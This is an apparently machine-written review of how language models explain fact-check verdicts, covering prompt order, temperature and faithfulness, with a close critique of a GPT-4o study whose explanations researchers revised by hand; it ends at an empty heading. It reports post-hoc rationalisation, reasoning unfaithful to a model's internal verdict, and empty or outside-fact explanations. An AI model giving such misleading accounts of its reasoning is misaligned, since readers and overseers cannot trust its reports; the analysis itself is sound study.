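# Fact-check explanations written by language models: vagueness, unstable verdicts and manual revision

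## How a language model is made to explain a fact-check verdict

Automated fact-checking is the use of software to judge whether a claim is true and to explain why. Professional fact-checkers, such as the journalists at the American site PolitiFact, choose a claim, look for evidence, publish a verdict and write an article justifying it. There is far more false material online than they can check by hand, so researchers have tried to automate parts of the job, in recent years mostly with large language models, which produce text by predicting one word after another. Readers cannot tell from the word "False" alone whether a verdict is a careful judgment or a mistake, so many systems add a short explanation, often two or three sentences long, of why the claim received its verdict.

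### From claim to explanation

In *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) reviewed 199 papers and divided fact-checking into four steps: finding a claim worth checking, retrieving evidence, verifying the claim against it, and writing the explanation.

Suppose someone posts, "Unbelievable. Eastmere has shut half its libraries since 2019 and nobody at city hall cares." The first step is to extract the claim that evidence could settle, "Eastmere has closed half of its public libraries since 2019." A search then finds a passage in the council's 2019 report that lists twelve public libraries, and one in its 2025 report that lists nine and mentions no new ones. Three of the twelve have closed, which is a quarter, so the verdict is "false." The explanation might read: "False. Council reports list twelve libraries in 2019 and nine in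 2025, so a quarter closed, not half."

PolitiFact uses six grades, from "true" to "pants on fire". Research datasets more often follow FEVER, a collection of claims based on Wikipedia, which has three labels: "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The last is an undecided verdict, meaning any answer that withholds judgment. If the search had found only the 2019 report, an undecided verdict would have been correct.

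Some systems skip the search and let the model supply evidence from memory. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers*, asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT, to give evidence, then a verdict, then an explanation. It got 51.8 percent of verdicts right, compared with 56.6 percent when the researchers supplied the evidence and used a plain prompt. One claim concerned a letter in which the actor Sean Connery refused to appear in an Apple commercial. The letter came from a satirical article, but the model treated it as genuine and cited it, including the date.

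The earliest systems built explanations from sentences that journalists had already written. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations*, the first study of the problem, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small language model to pick four sentences from PolitiFact's own report, which averaged about 900 words, so that together they came close to the journalists' summary. This method works only after a journalist has finished the report. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) found few other attempts at the time. In one of them, Stammbach and Ash had GPT-3 write new summaries for FEVER claims instead of extracting sentences. JustiLM, a 2024 system, wrote explanations from retrieved documents and needed the journalists' articles only for training. Meanwhile, researchers such as Cao and colleagues had begun prompting general-purpose models to do the task, and prompting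 is now among the most common methods. The newest systems try to write the whole fact-checking article. Truong and Tian (2026) note in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* that professional fact-checkers still preferred human-written articles to those of QRAFT, a system built on GPT-4o.

### Verdict given, verdict first, reasoning first

A language model generates each word based only on the text before it. The reasons can therefore affect the verdict only if the prompt asks for them first.

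In the verdict-given set-up, the prompt contains the claim, the evidence and the verdict, and the model only has to connect them. Cao and colleagues used prompts of this kind to test explanation on its own. Truong and Tian used one to generate full articles, giving a small open model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) the rating that professional fact-checkers had assigned. On 200 claims, switching from a plain prompt to this one raised the precision of the citations from 5 to 21 percent and their recall, which measures how fully the article cites its sources, from 14 to 30 percent. The score for whether the article implied what the fact-checkers' own article said rose only from 0.298 to 0.311. Knowing the verdict helped the model attach sources to sentences but did little to help it find the fact-checkers' reasons. The resulting text does not record how the model judged the claim, because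 the model did not have to judge it. Given the Eastmere passages and the label "True", it could well defend that label, perhaps by calling three closures in six years a drastic loss.

The verdict-first set-up asks the model for its own verdict and then for a justification. Vykopal and colleagues list many studies that prompt this way. The model prints "False" before it writes any of the explanation, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the verdict. The model then has to continue a text that contains "False", and the natural continuation is a reason why the claim is false, whatever produced the verdict. Researchers call the result post-hoc rationalisation, a justification made up afterwards. The explanation may still be right about the model, because the library counts may have driven both the verdict and the explanation, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. *Measuring and Mitigating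 Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) describes justifying an existing answer as the setting where rationalisation is most likely and hardest to detect.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, measured the difference on reading-comprehension questions, not fact-checks. They had GPT-5-mini predict how three small open models would answer a second question about a passage, with and without the model's explanation of its first answer. Explanations written after the answer improved the predictions by 3 to 4 percentage points, while reasoning written before the answer improved them by 18 to 24. Part of that advantage was not specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three, improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of the other models' answers by about 18. The reasoning evidently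 contained a good deal of information about the passage that any competent reader could use.

In the remaining set-up, reasoning-first, the model works through the evidence before giving a verdict. For Eastmere, it would write down twelve, nine and the difference, so the verdict could depend on the subtraction. The simplest version adds "Think step by step" to the prompt. Cao and colleagues tested this and, separately, adding a definition of the task. Each raised accuracy on English claims from 56.6 percent to at least 63.1 percent. Later results are mixed. Vykopal and colleagues cite work in which putting an explanation before the label made verdicts more accurate. *FaithLens* (2025), which presents a system for detecting statements that a source document does not support, found that the same change barely helped the general-purpose models it used for comparison.

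Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they affect the verdict either. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to predict the answers of five small open models from their internal activity just before the first word of reasoning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the predictions scored above 0.99 for most models on questions about anachronisms and social conduct, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where the models needed the reasoning most. When the researchers pushed the internal activity towards the opposite answer, the written reasoning often changed to support that answer. For example, one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. If fact-checking follows the same pattern, a model may already have a verdict on a familiar rumour before it starts reasoning, while the written steps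 would matter more for a claim like the one about Eastmere, which takes some arithmetic on fresh evidence.

Many current models don't fit neatly into one of these set-ups. They produce long internal reasoning and then a separate, shorter explanation, which is usually all that the reader of a fact-check sees. The two can differ. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) used a second model as a judge to look for mismatches, such as a guess in the internal reasoning that the explanation presented as the result of careful work.

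### Temperature

Chance also plays a part in the verdict. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next word, and the software draws one word at random, favouring those with high scores. Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly it favours them. With z_i for the score of word i and T for the temperature, the probability of that word is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

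where the sum runs over all the candidate words. Suppose the model has misread the Eastmere reports, and at the point where the verdict is due its scores are 2.0 for "True", 1.0 for "False" and 0.5 for "Unknown". (Other words have scores too, but assume they are negligible.) At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, which add up to 11.76, and 7.39 divided by 11.76 is 63 percent. At T = 0.5 every score doubles before the exponential, and the gaps widen.

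| Temperature | True | False | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48% | 29% | 23% |
| 1 | 63% | 23% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 11% | 4% |

When the prompt asks for the verdict first, the sampled verdict also determines what the explanation argues. Out of a hundred runs at T = 1 on the same two council reports, about 63 would produce "True" followed by an argument for it, and about 23 would produce "False" followed by an argument for that. Someone who sees only one run can't tell that others would give a different verdict. When the reasoning comes first, chance has an effect earlier, since an unlucky word in the third sentence can change the rest of the argument.

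Researchers often lower the temperature to make the output steadier. Truong and Tian chose 0.2, at which the model in the example would choose the top-scoring word more than 99 percent of the time. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring word instead. Lowering the temperature doesn't change the scores themselves. In the example, the correct verdict, "False", becomes rarer as the temperature falls, dropping from 23 percent to 11 and finally to zero. If "Unknown" had the score of 2.0 and "True" had 0.5, the model would answer "Unknown" on every run at temperature zero, however clearly the evidence settled the matter. A low temperature makes the answers repeatable, but experiments have to measure whether they are correct.

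The temperature setting is not always available either. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who set the temperature to 0.2 quotes an error message stating that the model supports only the default of 1. According to *temperature parameter not supported in gpt*, a help page from the software vendor Braintrust, GPT-5.1 and later versions accept a temperature only when reasoning is turned off.

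### Four qualities of an explained verdict

People who call an explanation "good" may mean any of four things, none of which guarantees the others. The verdict may be correct. The explanation may be faithful to the evidence, meaning that the evidence supports every statement in it. It may be faithful to the model, meaning that it describes what actually led the model to the verdict. Or it may be informative, meaning that the reader learns something about why the claim is true or false.

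Consider "False. The available records do not support this claim." For Eastmere the verdict is correct and the sentence agrees with the evidence, yet the reader learns nothing about libraries. *FaithLens* gives real cases of this. Asked about a statement involving the Lanham Act, the American trademark law, OpenAI's o1 merely noted that the document did not mention the act, without taking the statement apart or citing what the document did contain. (The comparison served to show off a rival system, but the example speaks for itself.)

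Atanasova and colleagues tested informativeness directly by showing two people each explanation without its verdict and asking them whether the claim was true or false. Both people answered correctly for 40 percent of the journalists' summaries, compared with 24 to 30 percent of the texts made up of sentences the models had picked. Both said the text gave too little information to decide for 6.5 percent of the journalists' summaries and 19 to 25 percent of the models' selections. The two readers disagreed about nearly half of the journalists' summaries, so those summaries are not a reliable standard by this measure either.

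An informative explanation can still include details that the evidence doesn't support. "False. After a budget cut, Eastmere closed three of its twelve libraries" has the right verdict and the right numbers, but neither council report mentions a budget cut. The model added it, which makes the explanation unfaithful to the evidence even if the cut did happen. An informative explanation can also be faithful to its evidence and give the wrong verdict, because the evidence itself is wrong. If the search had returned a newspaper story that wrongly counted three branches under repair as closed, the model could write "True. The newspaper reports that six of twelve libraries have shut."

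Faithfulness to the model is the hardest of the four to judge. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that no one can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model had reached its answer would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, and would rather ask how faithful it is and for which inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) adopts the practical criterion that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs.

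Suppose the model called the Eastmere claim false because "closed half" sounded like the exaggeration of an angry post, and afterwards wrote the explanation that nine of the twelve libraries are still open. The verdict is correct, the evidence supports the whole explanation, and the reader has learned something. The reader will also expect the verdict to change if the numbers do. If three more libraries closed, leaving six of the twelve, the claim would be true, but this model would still answer "False".

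## GPT-4o limited to wording or speaker details: the prompts, the failures and the repairs

Some automated systems judge a claim without looking for evidence, relying instead on cues that people take as signs of credibility, such as emotional wording or the speaker's record with fact-checkers. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied whether explanations built on such cues help people recognise false claims, and what happens when two explanations contradict each other. They had GPT-4o, the latest GPT model at the time, write the explanations and repaired some of the text by hand before using it.

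A content explanation is based only on the claim's wording and structure, and a social explanation only on who made the claim and in what setting. If a candidate for the city council had posted the complaint about Eastmere's libraries, a content explanation might cite the outraged "Unbelievable" as a flaw and a social explanation might cite candidates' motive to exaggerate, but neither would use the council reports.

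### The claims and the prompts

The researchers used 237 claims from PolitiFact, 104 graded "true" and 133 graded "false". They left out claims with partial grades because those grades are ambiguous, and "pants on fire" claims because they might be too easy to spot. They collected 43 true and 72 false claims about COVID-19 by hand, and drew 61 true and 61 false political claims at random from LIAR. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, assembled that dataset from 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact had checked, with details about each speaker. The researchers compared PolitiFact's ratings with other sources, such as the fact-checking site Snopes. When they found no other source, they checked PolitiFact's justification for concrete evidence.

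The prompt for content explanations cast GPT-4o as an "AI explanation expert" and told it to analyse the claim's syntax, semantics and structure. It then asked whether the claim was true or false, based on an analysis "exclusively" related to linguistic cues typical of misinformation. As in the verdict-first set-up described earlier, the model had to give its decision before its explanation, which had to concentrate on the wording. The prompt for social explanations had the same form but added five details: the speaker's name, job title, party and record with PolitiFact, and the setting of the claim, such as a debate or a radio interview.

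The content prompt listed no particular cues, and neither prompt explained what should count for or against a claim. Gong and colleagues left that to whatever GPT-4o had learned in training, so that it could pick up patterns of wording missing from any fixed list. They set the temperature to zero and limited each answer to 150 tokens (words or word fragments), roughly 110 English words. They wanted two or three sentences, but a token limit only cuts an answer off, and the prompts in the paper's appendix don't mention a number of sentences. One of the four content explanations in the appendix is four sentences long.

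In LIAR, the speaker's record consists of five counts, one for each PolitiFact grade below "true". For Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential candidate, they are 19, 32, 34, 58 and 33, from "pants on fire" up to "mostly true". The counts include the claim under examination, and Wang warns researchers to subtract it first. Gong and colleagues don't mention doing so. One statement would hardly change Romney's record, but if PolitiFact had checked a speaker only once, a single "false" would reveal the verdict, and five zeros would show that the claim was rated "true".

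GPT-4o wrote the two explanations in separate requests. The team wanted plenty of cases where the explanations conflicted, and the model tended to make them agree when asked for both at once. The researchers argue that readers often face such conflicts, for instance when a trustworthy source writes in an emotional style, and that most detection systems hide them by merging all the cues into one score. In a final request, the team asked GPT-4o for an overall verdict based on both analyses. The appendix doesn't include the prompt for this step.

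The two explanations conflicted in 58.04 percent of cases. Gong and colleagues take this as a hint that conflicting cues may be common in the real world, but the rate could equally have come from the procedure. Two coins tossed separately disagree half the time, so 58 percent is about what two largely unrelated verdicts would produce.

### Steady verdicts, often wrong

The researchers ran the whole procedure three times, and the overall verdict stayed the same 98.25 percent of the time. Accuracy was 67.45 percent, compared with 56 percent for answering "false" to all 237 claims.

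The high consistency is unsurprising, because three runs of one prompt at temperature zero are largely the same computation. The researchers kept only claims whose verdict never changed, which removed the few inconsistent verdicts but not the ones that were consistently wrong.

Unexpectedly, the overall verdict was right for only 43.67 percent of claims when the content and social explanations agreed, but for 87.22 percent when they conflicted. The plain average of these figures is 65.4 percent, and their average weighted by the reported shares of agreement and conflict is 68.9 percent. Neither matches the reported 67.45 percent. Swapping the two figures, in case they were reversed by accident, gives a weighted average of 61.9 percent, which is further off. The figures of 98.25 and 58.04 percent also don't correspond to whole numbers of claims out of 237. The percentages probably refer to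 different subsets of the claims, but Gong and colleagues do not give the underlying counts.

It is still possible to work out roughly how good the separate verdicts were. When two explanations conflict and the only labels are true and false, exactly one of them is right, so between them they score 50 percent. When they agree, both are right 43.67 percent of the time. Combining these, the average accuracy of the content and social verdicts comes to about 47 percent under any of the weightings above. GPT-4o's readings of wording and speaker were, on average, slightly worse than tossing a coin. (One kind may have been better than the other. The paper has no separate scores.)

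The overall verdict may have reached 87 percent in the cases of conflict because GPT-4o had memorized something about many of the claims, since PolitiFact publishes its verdicts online. This is more likely than that GPT-4o followed the same kind of explanation every time, which would require the other kind to be right for only about 26 percent of all claims. That is hard to believe of either kind. The model may have followed the explanations when they agreed and relied on what it had memorized when they conflicted. If this guess is right, neither explanation gives the real reason for the overall verdict.

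### How much wording and speaker can tell

GPT-4o scored poorly, but other research suggests that someone better at reading cues could not have got much more out of the same material. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) pooled 25 years of attempts to detect lies from text and found an average accuracy of 74.4 percent, where guessing would get 50. Large language models had not raised that average. Part of the accuracy comes from combining many cues. In earlier work that Loconte and colleagues cite, programs that counted categories of words reached only about 55 percent when tested on single cues.

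Even 74 percent is probably too high for fact-checking. These studies concern lying, in which the writer knows the statement is false, and the largest group of them dealt with fake reviews. Someone who repeats a false rumour in good faith isn't lying, so their wording may contain nothing to detect.

Accuracy on PolitiFact claims is much lower, though these tests also use more labels. Wang trained several classifiers on LIAR to predict all six grades. The best one that used only the text scored 27.0 percent, compared with 20.8 percent for always choosing the most common grade. Adding every available detail about the speaker and setting raised this to 27.4 percent, but adding only the speaker's record lowered it to 24.1 percent.

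Those were small models from 2017, but GPT-4o did no better when it had only the claim and the speaker's name. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave it these for 6,137 PolitiFact claims, without telling it to confine itself to cues. It chose the right one of six grades 27 percent of the time. When the researchers added summaries of PolitiFact articles, accuracy rose to 86 percent. They conclude that models lack the right information more than the ability to reason about it. Their test can't really separate the two, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, which the model could often copy. A version of GPT-4o with web search reached 77 percent without summaries, but 46 percent of its fact-checks linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, so it too had often found the answer ready-made.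 Still, GPT-4o clearly needed to find something out about the claim, and the prompts in the study by Gong and colleagues were written to prevent that.

### Outside facts, "Unknown" and empty sentences

Much of what went wrong with the explanations probably happened because the prompts required a firm verdict from material that could not support one. GPT-4o sometimes brought in outside knowledge, sometimes declined to answer, and sometimes wrote something that only sounded like a reason.

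In some explanations, GPT-4o used facts that the prompt had not supplied, such as historical records or the speaker's past actions. Gong and colleagues suggest that this may come from the model's "generative nature", but this explains little. A famous politician's name in a prompt makes words about that politician more likely, and an instruction to ignore background knowledge doesn't remove it. The wording of the prompt may also have contributed. The instruction was to analyse the cues "provided", but the word "exclusively" was attached to socio-contextual cues typical of misinformation in general. A speaker's past conduct is surely one of those cues, so GPT-4o could arguably mention it and still follow the instructions.

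One explanation in the appendix looks like a case that the revision missed. It concerns Romney's statement that Bain Capital, his investment firm, had helped to start a childcare company called Bright Horizons. The social explanation relies on his "long-term association with Bain Capital". The claim implies some association but doesn't show how long it lasted, and none of the five kinds of detail in the prompt obviously covers that. The detail is true and more relevant than anything else in the explanation, which is presumably why a model justifying "True" would use it.

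The "Unknown" verdicts broke the prompt's instructions, which allowed only "A: True" and "B: False", but they were often the most defensible answers. For example, the claim "Eastmere has closed half of its public libraries since 2019" is hard to judge without council reports. Its grammar is simple, its tone is neutral, and it would read the same whether the council had closed three libraries or six.

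GPT-4o may also withhold judgment unusually often. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on a collection of 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 73 percent, but it declined to classify 43 percent of the claims, compared with 10 percent for a small Llama model. Developers can prevent abstentions by having the software accept only "True" or "False", but the model would then have to choose based on the same inadequate information, and nobody would know that it might otherwise have abstained.

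Other explanations had no content. The researchers give one example: "The analysis the claim indicate that it is inaccurate." (GPT-4o rarely makes grammatical mistakes like these, so the sentence may have been miscopied.) The explanation mentions an analysis but reports no findings from it. GPT-4o had already printed "False", and there was perhaps nothing in the wording to object to, so the easiest continuation was to repeat the verdict as though it were a finding. The prompt had also used the word "analysis" several times.

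Some uninformative explanations are harder to spot. Another claim in the appendix is John McCain's statement that Barack Obama's plan called for "mandates and fines for small businesses", which PolitiFact rated false. According to the content explanation, which the researchers evidently considered good enough to show, the claim lacks detail and context. That is accurate, but statements in LIAR average about 18 tokens, so the same criticism would fit nearly all of them, true or false. A reader would not learn from it whether Obama's plan included fines for small businesses.

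All of these failures occurred at temperature zero, so random word choice cannot be the main cause. Tiny numerical differences between runs can still change a close verdict, which may be why verdict consistency fell slightly short of 100 percent. But rerunning a prompt that returned "Unknown" would most likely return "Unknown" again. Fixing the problem would require changing the prompt, supplying evidence, or allowing the model to abstain.

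### The New York quarantine claim

On 17 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread through New York, Governor Andrew Cuomo told a news conference, "No city in the state can quarantine itself without state approval." PolitiFact rated the claim true in *Cuomo correctly says no quarantine without state approval* (Ramos, 2020), based on a state law that lets the governor override local measures in an emergency and an order of 7 March that required approval for local actions. A former general counsel of the state health department told Ramos that the answer was complicated because local governments have some emergency powers, but that the state probably had the final say.

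The version of GPT-4o's content explanation that the researchers used contains two criticisms of the sentence. One is that the word "No" is absolute and may oversimplify. Absolute words are a reasonable cause for suspicion, and the lawyer's answer shows that there was some complexity behind this one. But some absolute rules are true, such as "No person under 35 can become president of the United States."

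The explanation is wrong about the other fault. It describes "can quarantine itself without state approval" as passive voice that leaves it unclear who is responsible for the approval. The phrase is active because the city does the quarantining, even though the city is also the object. A passive version would be "no city can be quarantined". It is also clear who has to approve, because the claim names the state.

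After choosing 24 claims for the experiments, the team, which included an expert in misinformation detection, reviewed all their explanations, including the one that wrongly called Cuomo's wording passive, against a list of cues from the research literature. The list treats active voice as a sign of truth and passive voice as a sign of misinformation, so the mistake turned a point in favour of Cuomo's claim into a point against it. The review was meant to ensure that the explanations reflected how misinformation detectors reach their decisions. Such a detector might cite passive voice as suspicious, which is perhaps why nobody looked closely at the verb.

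The same text also refers to "his statement", although the content prompt did not mention a speaker. GPT-4o may have recognised Cuomo's words or assumed that the speaker was a man, or an editor may have added the pronoun. If the model recognised him, its content verdict wasn't based on wording alone, and the name could have influenced it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports systematic differences in how four models rated political statements depending on which country the author was said to come from.

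The social explanation reaches the right answer. Its reasoning is that a governor should know state law and that a news conference attracts enough scrutiny to encourage accuracy. But the same reasoning would support anything a governor told the press about state policy, including false statements. The explanation doesn't mention the Executive Law or the order of 7 March either.

The appendix contains three more social explanations, and the setting of the claim plays a part in each.

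| Speaker and setting | PolitiFact rating | What the explanation makes of the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cuomo, news conference | True | Scrutiny encourages accuracy |
| Romney, Republican National Convention | True | Scrutiny encourages accuracy |
| McCain, political debate | False | Debates encourage exaggeration |
| Senator Ron Johnson, radio interview | False | Informal talk invites unsupported opinion |

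One could easily argue the opposite in every row. A party convention is at least as partisan as a debate, and a debate has an opponent on stage who is eager to point out mistakes. The explanations also use the speaker's record selectively. The one for McCain's claim cites his mixed record as a reason for doubt, while the one for Romney's leaves his record out, although LIAR lists 51 statements by him in the two lowest grades. The researchers picked these four examples, so they may not be typical, but in them the model seems to have chosen its verdict first and then interpreted the cues to match, as one might expect from a prompt that asks for the verdict first.

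### What the manual revision changed

Gong and colleagues say they revised the explanations by hand wherever they found outside facts, "Unknown" verdicts or vague sentences. They don't report how often each problem occurred or how much text they rewrote. Three runs over 237 claims, with two explanations each, would have produced 1,422 texts, and the experiments used 48 of them. The problems could have affected a few of those 48 or most of them. The researchers also write that their prompts gave more relevant and specific explanations than the others they tried, but they publish no scores for the alternatives, so readers can't tell whether a different prompt would have needed fewer repairs.

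The repairs also varied widely in size. Deleting a stray fact about a senator leaves most of an explanation intact. Replacing an empty sentence means finding a reason that GPT-4o had failed to give, so a person is then writing the explanation. An "Unknown" verdict is the most awkward to repair, because the experiments needed every explanation to point towards true or false. Someone had to choose a direction or drop the claim, and Gong and colleagues don't describe how they decided. The team knew PolitiFact's rating for every claim. If an editor settled a case with that rating in mind, the explanation would have been more accurate than anything the model could produce alone. It is also unclear whether the accuracy and conflict figures are from before or after the revision.

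DeVerna and colleagues also had to repair some of their output. Their software couldn't read the format of 1,035 of the 233,222 responses, or fewer than one in 200, so they had another model copy out the label and justification without altering them. They then compared 109 of the results with the originals and found that every label matched. This was a simpler problem than a vague explanation, but their account is easier to assess because it gives the number of responses affected and the result of a check on the repair.

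Psychologists testing whether content explanations persuade people have good reason to remove social information from them, because doing so makes the comparison cleaner. But the results shouldn't be treated as a test of GPT-4o, since people in the reader experiments judged claims with the help of text that a model had drafted and researchers had selected, revised and reviewed. A platform that ran the same prompts on thousands of posts a day would have no one to do that work, and its users would see the "Unknown" verdicts and the empty sentences. Gong and colleagues suggest that researchers in other fields can apply the method by supplying the claim and details about its source, though some topics, such as climate misinformation, may require changes to the prompts. Those researchers would also need someone to edit the text and check its grammar.

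## How readers judged claims after reading the repaired explanations

Gong and colleagues tested the revised explanations on American readers in two experiments. In the first, 213 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays research participants, each judged eight claims about COVID-19. One group judged the claims without help. The others judged each claim before and after reading an explanation. Depending on the group, they read a content explanation, a social explanation, one of each that agreed, or one of each that conflicted. Each group had 40 to 45 people.

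The researchers did not show readers GPT-4o's verdict, because readers might have deferred to it without weighing the explanation. Most could probably infer the verdict from the explanation anyway. For example, the content explanation for a claim that vaccinated athletes were "dropping dead on the field" ends by likening the claim to misinformation. The researchers asked readers of single explanations whether the text called the claim true or false, and readers of pairs whether the two explanations agreed. They kept only people who answered correctly. The results therefore describe people who had read the explanations with some care, which many users of a social network would not do.

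| Explanation | Claims judged correctly | Usefulness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | – |
| Content | 73.1% | 4.39 |
| Social | 70.6% | 4.55 |
| Both, agreeing | 85.1% | 5.74 |
| Both, conflicting | 60.6% | 4.84 |

People who read one explanation scored 13 to 15 percentage points higher than people who read none, and the kind of explanation made no significant difference. People who read two explanations that agreed scored 27 points higher, while those who read two that conflicted did about as well as people who read none.

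Even so, readers shown conflicting pairs of explanations rated them as more useful than other readers rated single explanations. Gong and colleagues suspected that these readers were favoring whichever explanation matched what they already believed, but they were no more stubborn than the rest. Comments in the second experiment suggested another reason, that a contradiction makes some people think harder. The effect may be weak, because ratings varied so much within each group that, on a standard test, two groups with the same true average would differ by 0.45 or more about one time in ten. Gong and colleagues put this probability below one in a thousand, perhaps because they counted several answers from one reader as separate observations.

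### A second explanation that contradicts the one before

For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 231 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, another site for paid online tasks, and added political claims. This time, readers saw one explanation before first judging a claim, then saw the other kind of explanation and judged the claim again. Each reader saw some pairs of explanations that agreed and some that conflicted. Control groups judged claims without explanations. The table shows the share of correct judgments and the unweighted average of the results for agreeing and conflicting pairs.

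| Topic and first explanation | Agreeing pairs | Conflicting pairs | Average | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, content first | 74% | 32% | 53% | 48% |
| COVID-19, social first | 69% | 35% | 52% | 48% |
| Politics, content first | 70% | 29% | 50% | 56% |
| Politics, social first | 78% | 22% | 50% | 56% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that conflicting explanations "do not significantly improve detection accuracy". This understates the result, since people who read them scored 12 to 34 points lower than people who read no explanation. The researchers left the control groups out of their statistical tests, so they did not test this drop.

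The drop is also strange. When two explanations conflict, exactly one is right, so guessing at random would score about 50 percent. A reader who scores 22 percent chooses the wrong explanation almost four times in five. A preference for one kind of explanation shouldn't cause this, because the researchers alternated which kind matched GPT-4o's overall verdict, so each kind should have been right about half the time. A habit of following whichever explanation came last shouldn't cause it either.

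A likelier reason is that people tended to get these particular claims wrong anyway, and one of the two explanations supported their wrong answers. The averages in the table fit this. If each reader saw as many agreeing pairs as conflicting ones, which seems likely though the researchers don't say so, people with explanations were right 50 to 53 percent of the time overall, compared with 48 and 56 percent for the control groups. By this estimate, the explanations didn't improve overall accuracy in the second experiment, and readers did well on one set of claims and badly on another.

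Gong and colleagues also report that, for COVID-19 claims, the gap between agreeing and conflicting pairs was much wider when the social explanation came first. They found this only on a second measure of accuracy, which accounts for readers' confidence. On that measure, agreeing pairs that began with a content explanation scored 36.84, exactly half of their ordinary score of 73.68. No other agreeing pairs dropped by more than about 11 points. Because the effect depends heavily on that one odd figure, it is weak evidence for advice about which explanation to show first.

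### Agreement or correctness

The researchers' main recommendation is that designers make content and social explanations agree. This is puzzling given their figures for GPT-4o. When its two explanations agreed, they were right for only 43.67 percent of claims, yet people who read agreeing pairs in the first experiment scored 85.1 percent. If the pairs they read were right just as rarely, these readers would have had to reject the wrong answer for about 73 percent of the misleading pairs, even if they made no mistakes when a pair was right. People with no explanations were right only 57.7 percent of the time, so it is hard to believe that others did so much better after reading two arguments for the wrong answer.

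The agreeing pairs in the experiment were therefore probably right far more often than GPT-4o's agreeing pairs in general. Gong and colleagues don't report how many were right. They selected claims on which GPT-4o's verdict was stable, and balanced true claims against false ones, but they don't mention selecting for correct explanations. The three agreeing pairs in their appendix, about the athletes, Romney's childcare company and Obama's plan for small businesses, all support the correct verdict. Three pairs drawn at random from GPT-4o's output would all be right about one time in twelve, though the researchers may have picked clear examples. However, in another appendix they compare accurate with inaccurate explanations among the agreeing pairs, which would make sense only if some of those pairs were wrong.

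The 41 readers each judged eight claims, and their mean score was 85.06 percent with a standard deviation of 5.02. These figures are possible only if every reader got either six or seven claims right, so nobody got all eight. Perhaps readers mostly went along with the pairs, and one pair was wrong. A single very hard claim would have had the same effect.

If most of the agreeing pairs were right, readers may have benefited from reading two arguments for the right answer rather than from the agreement itself, since a conflicting pair always includes an argument for the wrong answer. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to report results for agreeing pairs that were wrong.

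The claims may also have differed in difficulty. As Gong and colleagues describe the procedure, each claim had one pair of explanations, so the agreeing and conflicting groups judged different claims. (Part of this description must be inaccurate, because only 12 of the 24 selected claims were about COVID-19, too few to give each group eight of its own.) Readers in the first experiment seldom changed their minds after reading, and the rate of change did not differ significantly between the groups. If the agreeing group had started at 57.7 percent, they would have had to correct more than two of their eight answers on average to reach 85 percent. More likely, they were well above 57.7 percent before reading the explanations. The researchers collected these earlier judgments but don't report how accurate they were.

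In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 German-speaking adults whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model judged each car from its photographs, from its specifications, and from both together. The researchers chose cars for which the combined advice was right exactly 75 percent of the time, whether or not the photographs and specifications had led to the same answer, so that agreement did not predict correctness. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the separate judgments.

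People followed the advice more when they saw that the separate judgments agreed, although agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. Seeing the judgments conflict made no difference. Across all the cars, people who saw the separate judgments accepted correct advice 75 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for those who did not see them. But they also overruled wrong advice less often, 36 percent of the time compared with 42 percent. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found a similar pattern with panels of AI advisers. Consensus raised reliance, while disagreement did not necessarily lead to better decisions.

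Contradictions in an explanation can help readers if they expose a mistake. In a question-answering experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people who received a wrong answer from an AI still answered correctly 30.3 percent of the time if its explanation contradicted itself, and 16.7 percent if it did not. One such explanation said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, so readers could check the share themselves. An explanation that says a claim sounds exaggerated but comes from a senator gives readers no such calculation to make.

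Gong and colleagues suggest that a system could rewrite whichever explanation contradicts its final verdict, for instance by adding that credible sources sometimes share misinformation. They warn that this could make the system look more certain than it should. Going by their figures, the rewritten pairs would usually be right, because GPT-4o's overall verdict was correct for 87 percent of the claims on which its explanations conflicted. The pairs that agreed without rewriting would be the bigger problem, because they would support the wrong answer 56 percent of the time and readers would find them the most convincing.

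### Flagging suspicious wording compared with citing evidence

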